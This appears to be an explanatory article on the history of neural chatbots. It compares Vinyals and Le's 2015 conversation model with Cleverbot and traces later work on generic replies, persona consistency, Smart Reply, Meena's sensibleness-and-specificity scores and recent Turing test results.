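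The transcripts show how much of the form of conversation the NCM had learned without any rules. In the purpose-of-life conversation, the person asks about the purpose of six things, and five of the replies begin with "to" and a verb, as a good answer should. The question "is morality and ethics the same?" gets "yes, sir", and a request for examples of moral actions gets "i'm not a moralist". Nearly all of the 19 morality replies are grammatical, and about half connect recognisably with the line before. In 2015 that was a considerable result for a network trained only to predict the next sentence in noisy subtitles.

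### Cleverbot on the same subjects

Vinyals and Le also put some of the philosophical questions to Cleverbot. When asked "what is moral?", Cleverbot gave a definition, "the quality of being in accord with standards of right or good conduct". The NCM gave an ungrammatical answer, "what empowered humanity, what intellectual the essence is". On the purpose of life, Cleverbot replied that its purpose was to forward its species and make life easier for future generations. This answer is fuller, and arguably more thoughtful, than the NCM's "to serve the greater good".

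Cleverbot did worse on the other two questions. When asked "what is immoral?", it replied with a question about the objective of "sistetic life", which means nothing. When asked for the purpose of being intelligent, it said the purpose of life was to love God and love people. The NCM's answer to that question, "to find out what it is", at least fits.

The judges preferred the NCM to Cleverbot by 97 to 60 on the full set of questions, and four questions can't overturn that result. But these four weaken the case that the NCM's philosophical lines were a sign of something new, because Cleverbot returned lines that people had once typed, and they sounded just as wise. None of the five press reports reprinted Cleverbot's answers, so their readers couldn't compare them with the NCM's. Digital Trends' *Google's new chatbot wants to live forever and fix your computer* was fairer than most in calling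 the NCM's discussion of the meaning of life "interestingly disjointed".

### A lawyer and a doctor

In the first printed conversation with the subtitle version, the NCM's answers describe a woman called Julia, born on 20 July 1977, who comes from "out in the boonies". The answers sound like one person's, but they have little chance to conflict because hardly any of the questions overlap. When Vinyals and Le asked about its job in two different ways, they got conflicting answers, first a lawyer and then a doctor.

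The training text mixed lines from many unidentified speakers, so the network could learn how people in films tend to answer each wording of a question, but not how any one person would answer both wordings. The philosophical conversation is inconsistent in the same way. "Life", "living" and "existence" mean nearly the same thing there, but the NCM gives them three unrelated purposes, so the transcript contains no single view on the meaning of life that a headline could report.

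Vinyals and Le saw this inconsistency as perhaps a more serious drawback than the short and unsatisfying answers, though they thought it was to be expected from such a simple model and dataset. In their closing discussion they write that the lack of a coherent personality makes it difficult for the system to pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. A judge may ask about the same thing twice, and the NCM gave inconsistent answers to two ordinary questions about work.

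## Did later work fix the faults, and how did Cleverbot compare?

The NCM's contradictory answers about its job and its generic replies were common faults in seq2seq chatbots. A team at Microsoft worked on each within a year. Cleverbot was still online in 2020, when a group at Google that included Quoc Le tested it against two much larger neural chatbots.

### Why "i don't know" wins

A network can learn exactly how people reply and still produce dull replies, because the program outputs only the most probable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that film characters who hear "how old are you?" give their age 60% of the time, split evenly among 40 ages, so each age has a probability of 1.5%. Their most common single reply is "i don't know", at 5%. The program will then always output "i don't know", although most characters gave their age.

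Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network they trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. It ranked "I don't know" first and "I'm fine" second as replies to "How old are you?", with "Twenty-five" well below both. Only 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data contained "I don't know", but four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of their standard seq2seq model's replies.

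Their remedy was to penalise replies that are likely after any message. If S is the message and T the reply, the program picks the T with the highest value of

score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T | S) is the probability of the reply after this message, p(T) is its probability regardless of the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is the usual choice of the likeliest reply. With λ = 1, the score measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. Continuing the invented example with λ = 0.5:

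| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i don't know | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| twenty-five | 0.015 | 0.0001 | −4.20 | 0.41 |

"Twenty-five" now wins because people rarely say it except in answer to a question like this one.

Fluent sentences are also likely after any message, so the penalty led the program to favour ungrammatical ones. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words of a reply, which largely determine the rest. They used the new score only when choosing replies, not during training, so they could adjust λ without retraining the network.

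They tested this method on about 2,000 pairs of lines from film scripts that name the speakers. The BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the recorded one, rose from 1.28 to 1.74 out of 100, which is still very low. Variety improved far more. The ratio of different words to total words produced more than tripled, from 0.0056 to 0.0184.

More variety doesn't guarantee better replies. In Li and colleagues' random sample, "How much time do you have here?" gets "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." instead of "I don't know." But "I'm losing my grip" gets "I'm the only one in the world", which is hardly more helpful than the standard model's "I don't know what you are talking about".

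Human judges rated a related version instead of this one. Trained on Twitter, it lists many likely replies, then reorders them using a second network that estimates how likely the original message is, given the reply. "I don't know" scores badly because it gives almost no clue to the question. Five judges compared each of 1,000 replies with a rival system's. The reordered replies had an average advantage of 0.11 over the standard model with beam search (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), and 0.08 over greedy choice, the procedure that Vinyals and Le describe. The advantage is small, and the researchers had told the judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the test shows that the method works as designed, not that people enjoy talking to it more.

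Reordering also has practical drawbacks. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that it requires a sufficiently varied list of candidates and a trained backward network. On subtitles, Li and colleagues found that the candidates were dull, so reordering them helped less than the direct penalty.

### The same design in an email program

Google was using the NCM's design in a product by 2016. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe a feature of the email app Inbox by Gmail that suggests three short answers to a message. An LSTM reads the email and estimates the probability of each possible reply. They say this approach is most similar to Vinyals and Le's, but note that an on-topic reply can be enough for a film chatbot, whereas an email often contains a request that the reply has to address.

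They added several safeguards around the network:

- A smaller network first estimates whether the user is likely to reply at all. It lets through about 11% of messages and filters out newsletters, sensitive topics and open-ended questions.
- The LSTM can choose only from a prepared list of replies. The team collected sentences that many users had written, grouped them by meaning, and had people check the groups. The list is meant to exclude replies such as "Leave me alone" and "your the best!"
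- A penalty lowers the score of replies that fit many messages. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten.
- The program never shows two replies with the same purpose. If the leading suggestions include a yes and no refusal, it searches again for a refusal to put in third place.

For the meeting question, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Smart Reply helped with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from phones. When the team turned off the rules for variety, clicks on suggestions fell by a relative 7.5% or so. A later paper, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), describes a system with the same kind of initial filter and the same rule about offering both a yes and a no.

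Kannan and colleagues also tested how much the incoming message helped the network choose replies. The network ranked the user's actual reply among its top ten choices in 48% of cases, compared with 32% for a program that ignored the message and always ranked the most common replies first.

The design succeeded in Smart Reply, but in a much easier setting than open conversation. The user chose whether to send a suggestion, and the program returned sentences that people had already written, as Cleverbot did, using the neural network to choose among them.

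### A vector for each speaker

The lists in Smart Reply did not make a chatbot's personality more consistent. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) shows that a seq2seq model trained on Twitter had the same problem as the NCM. Its replies gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and its age as 16, then 18. But Twitter data, unlike subtitles, includes a label for who wrote each message.

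The team gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, an initially random list of numbers. At each step of a reply, the network receives the previous word, its own hidden state and the vector of the user it is imitating. Backpropagation adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network during training, so nobody has to enter a user's age or home town.

Users who write alike get similar vectors, so the network can infer answers that a user never gave. If one user with British habits of speech has said that he lives in the UK, the network becomes more likely to produce that answer for another user with similar habits, even if nobody asked her where she lives.

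To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" They collected answers from the model with speaker vectors for 20 randomly chosen users, which gave 480 pairs. Five judges compared each pair with the answers of a model without speaker vectors. Excluding ties, they found the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases. It was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, while the model without vectors was clearly more consistent in 1.6%.

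The gain is real but small, and Li and colleagues call their improvements "not spectacular". One simulated user consistently said that he lived in Jakarta and in Indonesia, but he had studied business in one answer and psychology in the other. Such mistakes are likely because the method uses a vector that pushes every answer towards the same sort of person but doesn't record what the chatbot has just said.

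Speaker vectors would also have been hard to apply to the NCM's subtitles, which don't label who is speaking. Li and colleagues trained a network on subtitles, then adapted it to 13 characters using scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. A version that added a vector for the person being addressed could put the right name into "Of course, I love you, Emily", but it did not score significantly better than the version with speaker vectors alone.

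### Cleverbot against newer chatbots

By January 2016, Existor was training a small network on Cleverbot's logs. It had a single layer of 256 units and generated replies word by word. Existor treated each logged conversation as one long sequence, so the network could carry information from earlier lines into a reply, which the subtitle version of the NCM could not do. When a user told the network that it was an "rnn", a recurrent neural network, it replied "no i'm not." Its second choice was "my name is cleverbot." Existor had not replaced the public chatbot with this model, but hoped to use such methods to build a new version of Cleverbot.

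*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) included the public Cleverbot in a large comparison and introduced Meena, a seq2seq model with 2.6 billion parameters. Meena was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations and used up to seven earlier turns as context for each reply. Its architecture was a variant of the transformer instead of an LSTM, but it was still trained to predict the next token.

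In their test, judges first decided whether each reply made sense in the conversation, counting contradictions against it. If it made sense, they then decided whether it was specific to what the other person had said. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks. The final score was the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

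The second question matters because a chatbot can seem sensible by saying very little. Adiwardana and colleagues built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, Microsoft's neural chatbot. None of the program's replies was specific, so its overall score was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

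The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, each chatbot replied to the same 1,477 prepared contexts of one to three turns, some drawn from Vinyals and Le's 200 questions. In the other, people chatted with each chatbot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns.

| | Prepared contexts | Free chats |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 86% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% | 72% |
| Cleverbot | 44% | 56% |
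| DialoGPT | 51% | 48% |

Cleverbot lost to DialoGPT on the prepared contexts but beat it in free chats, where its replies were more often sensible (68% to 57%) and specific (45% to 39%). Judges in 2015 had preferred the NCM's single replies to Cleverbot's, but that result did not settle which method was better, because five years later a retrieval chatbot could still outperform a neural one in longer conversations.

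Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that free-form chats let Cleverbot steer towards topics it handled well, and that it was good at the greetings and goodbyes that make up part of a short conversation. Its reliance on context may also have helped.

DialoGPT was at a disadvantage, however. Its makers had not released their program for choosing replies, so Adiwardana and colleagues wrote their own. They also had to leave out the step that reorders replies with a backward network, Li and colleagues' remedy for generic replies. They thought DialoGPT's replies were brief and generic, which may be partly because this step was missing.

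Meena's lead over both was too large for such details to explain. A full version of Meena, with better selection of replies and additional filters, scored 79% in free chats, while people scored 86%. The human score comes from company volunteers who knew they were talking to another person, so even these two scores weren't measured under identical conditions.

The team dealt with generic replies mostly by changing how Meena chose them. When asked why it liked the ocean, Meena with beam search produced variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The researchers instead had it draw 20 complete replies at random, according to the network's probabilities, and output the most probable one. Some of the resulting answers mentioned snorkelling and growing up in the desert, and the method raised the score by about ten points over drawing a single reply.

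Perplexity predicted conversation quality better than earlier researchers had expected. Among different versions of Meena, it accounted for 93% of the variation in the free-chat score, and versions with lower perplexity scored higher. Vinyals and Le had called next-token prediction the wrong objective, but getting better at it made Meena's replies more sensible and more specific, at least for models trained on the same data.

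The basic version of Meena still repeated itself in about a third of its free-form chats. One user asked whether it was lying and then said that the lie made them sad, and Meena kept answering that it would love to go to Japan. The team wrote a rule that discarded replies sharing long stretches with earlier ones, and the score rose from 74% to 79%. Vinyals and Le had hoped to do without such hand-written rules.

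### Passing for human

In 2025, Jones and Bergen gave much newer language models the Turing test, which Vinyals and Le had expected to be difficult for a system like theirs. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, a newspaper report on the study, gives the share of conversations in which judges took each machine for the human:

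| Model | With a persona instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 56% | 38% |

The persona instruction told the model to play a particular kind of person, with a certain tone and way of talking. With it, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times as often as the real person. They picked Llama 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing. Two older systems did much worse: ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked about 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that two models passed, but both needed the persona instruction.

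The instruction describing the chatbot serves the same purpose as Li and colleagues' speaker vectors, but more simply. A modern chatbot receives this description and the conversation so far before each reply, so it can use its earlier answers about its job. The NCM had neither the description nor the earlier conversation when it called itself a lawyer and then a doctor.

Later tests had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in Finnish, in a May 2026 experiment for which only 66 people registered. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, in more than 72,000 tests. Speech was harder to fake, and listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026) judged spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time overall.

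A percentage means little without the length and format of the test, since both affect the result. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and recognised the bots 60% of the time. The same paper points out that Turing's five minutes come from a prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not part of his criterion. Existor mentions informal tests in which Cleverbot scored 59% human and 42% human. The 59% is higher than Llama's 56%, but the tests were different, so the figures don't show that Cleverbot was the better imitator.

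All of these tests measure how well a machine passes for a person under particular conditions, not how much it knows or understands. GPT-4.5's result doubled with a persona, though its knowledge stayed the same. Asharq Al-Awsat similarly says that success shows a strong ability to imitate human interaction but doesn't establish understanding or consciousness.

A pass is also weak evidence that the NCM's two faults have gone. Adiwardana and colleagues note that entrants in Turing test contests often give vague answers to avoid detection. A judge with five minutes to question two partners also has little time to check consistency by asking either of them the same thing twice. Meena's free chats were longer, but its makers thought that even 28 turns might be too few to test long-term memory, and they counted contradictions together with every other kind of senseless reply. Li and colleagues'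 paired questions test consistency directly. A researcher could test a current model in a similar way by asking about its job at the start of a conversation and again in different words several hundred turns later.
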